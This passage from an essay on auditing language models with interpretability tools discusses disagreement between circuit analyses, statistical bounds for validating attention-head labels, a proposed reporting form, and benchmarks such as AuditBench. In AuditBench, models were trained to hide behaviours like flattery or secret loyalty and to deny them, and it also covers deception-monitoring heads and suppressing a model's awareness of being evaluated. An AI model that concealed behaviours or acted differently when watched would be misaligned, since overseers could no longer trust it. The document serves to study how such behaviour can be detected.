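Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks what this would mean for regulation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and a circuit is one possible way to do that. Mahale ran 15,840 versions of an analysis of the Mary and John task, varying seven choices within the range of published practice. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Among the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement placed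 the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

The 73.2% figure overstates the problem. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest ones chose the right name barely more often than chance. Few auditors would submit such a circuit. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. That is a fairer estimate, but it is still too high for a document meant to explain to a regulator how a system works.

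Mahale also disagrees with Makou and colleagues about whether different circuits do the same thing. Swapping parts between circuits, as Makou and colleagues did, is a better test of this than comparing the circuits' successes on individual sentences. Mahale says the circuits don't do the same thing because those successes were almost uncorrelated, but the successes of two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and fail on different sentences would also be nearly uncorrelated, although both circuits mostly do the task.

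Mahale proposes that an analyst list the choices a competent colleague could defend, run all of them and file a claim only if a large share of the results, such as 80%, agree. In Mahale's own data, the most common statement reached 41% agreement. An auditor could apply the rule to heads by reporting how often a head appears on the list for a given function across reasonable prompts, ablations and measures. The "safety heads" in Llama-2 would have scored poorly, because two ways of disabling heads gave lists that barely overlapped.

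### How many cases to check

Nobody can check a head on every possible text, but a random sample can limit how common exceptions are. If exceptions occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases and no exceptions, the rate is below about 1%.

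This bound is useful but weaker than it sounds. The deception monitor's alarms will be right half the time only if the head is active in fewer than 0.09% of honest contexts. To establish that, an auditor would need about 3,300 random honest contexts without a single activation. For alarms that are right 90% of the time, the auditor would need about 30,000.

The auditor's choice of sample also matters. A random sample of ordinary contexts shows how often the head is active when it shouldn't be, and a random sample of the head's activations shows how often the label describes what it is doing. Neither is good at finding cases where the label predicts activity but the head is inactive. Someone could read thousands of the line-width head's activations on years without noticing the cut-off at 1986 that Luger and colleagues found, because the head isn't active on later years. To find such exceptions,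 the auditor has to collect texts where the label predicts activity, in this case texts that contain years, and check where the head is inactive.

The texts that activate a head most strongly aren't a random sample, so they can't support the bound. The auditor also needs a description precise enough to identify exceptions, so a label like "moves relevant information" is too vague.

Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of text in the sample. It doesn't cover a new language, a new product or a deliberate search for inputs that break the rule. Even a 1% exception rate could mean 10,000 exceptions a day for a model that processes a million contexts daily.

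### A reporting form

An audit can avoid most of these problems by reporting six things along with the label. McDougall and colleagues come close to reporting all six in their study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

| Item | What to state | Example: copy suppression in head 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Where the texts came from, and whether anyone used them to choose the label | OpenWebText |
| Sense of "function" | An operation, a task role or an exclusive function | An operation: lower the logit of a predicted token that is already in the context |
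| Intervention | What replaced the head's output, at which positions, and how the auditor measured the effect | Averages replaced everything except copy suppression; KL divergence |
| Share explained | How much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text the description accounts for, and the baseline | 76.9% of its effect on predictions, against averaging out its whole direct effect |
| Exceptions | Known failures, and a bound on unseen ones | Function words such as "of"; the rule predicts the strength of attention poorly |
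| Other components tested | Random heads, likely backups and MLPs | Other heads in the last three layers, many of which scored above 50% |

The form also changes how an auditor would word a finding. In a made-up example, instead of writing "head 14.3 is the refusal head", the auditor could write: "On 400 harmful requests not used to select head 14.3, replacing the head's output with its average reduced refusals from 95% to 60%. The same change to any of 20 other heads in the layer left refusals at 93% or higher. Of 300 random passages in which head 14.3 was strongly active, 210 had nothing to do with harmful requests." These results would show that the head matters for refusal, that the model often refuses without it, and that the head's activity would be a poor way to monitor for harmful requests.

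*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared standards of this kind. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods too different to compare. The suggested checks include running a method on a random model, where it should fail, and reporting negative cases from random slices of data. The paper also warns that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. That is a fair objection to any form, including this one, because an auditor can fill in every row truthfully and still have chosen an uninformative dataset.

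### What published audits have relied on

The main published audits of 2025 and 2026 that describe their interpretability methods don't seem to have used head labels. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in training. They also suppressed its representations of being evaluated and tested whether it then behaved differently in scenarios designed to tempt it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists three methods: features from sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* looks for behaviours added by fine-tuning by comparing a model's weights with those of the original.

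*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to over 50% without access to the audited model's internals.

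Interpretability tools had mixed results in AuditBench. In one group of models that quietly opposed AI regulation, activation oracles raised the success rate from 0% to 88%, but they gave vague or noisy answers elsewhere. Features from sparse autoencoders helped less overall. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that revealed the right evidence in isolated tests often didn't help the auditing agent, which stopped using them too soon or followed false leads. So even an accurate head label might not improve an audit. AuditBench didn't test head labels, though, so it isn't direct evidence that they would do worse than features.

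### Are rough labels good enough for triage?

For the most part, a label doesn't have to meet these standards if auditors use it only to decide where to look. Most of the 2,088 contexts that the deception head flags aren't deceptive, but someone who read only the flagged contexts would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones after about a fiftieth of the reading.

AuditBench contains a real example of this, with features rather than heads. The agent looked at the features most active on 50 generic prompts and noticed several about AI governance and regulation. It guessed that the model had unusual opinions on the subject and wrote targeted questions to check. The guess was right, but a wrong guess wouldn't have mattered much, because the conclusion rested on the model's answers.

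An audit can use rough labels for triage and report what it finds, but it shouldn't treat unflagged places as safe. In the example, ten deceptive contexts never triggered the head, and they might have been the most important ones. If the auditor chose the head because it was active on known examples of deception, it may also be least reliable on kinds of deception that nobody has seen.

### Do features or parameter parts escape the problem?

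Smaller units can be more selective. Poldrack found that activity in a 40 mm-wide cube around Broca's area raised the odds that language was involved by a factor of 1.7. Shrinking the cube to 4 mm increased that factor to 4.5. Features and parts of weights could likewise be more selective than heads, which would directly improve a monitor.

Smaller units, such as features and neurons, also need labels, and those labels can fail for the same reasons. Lan and colleagues point out that a feature that seems to represent a concept may fail to activate on some examples of it, a problem called absorption. They recommend checking how many true examples the feature activates on. Smaller units also don't guarantee a unique explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternative neuron circuits in real models, more often when the model was unsure of its answer.

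The parts in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* come with a worst-case test, which makes it harder for an audit to miss a compensating component. The paper also divides attention layers and MLPs in the same way, so an auditor can look beyond heads for other components that do the same job. The researchers used their understanding of the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, a first demonstration that such descriptions can guide changes to the weights. But the decomposition reproduces even this small model only roughly, so an auditor who wanted to show that no other part does the job would also have to rule out whatever the decomposition misses.
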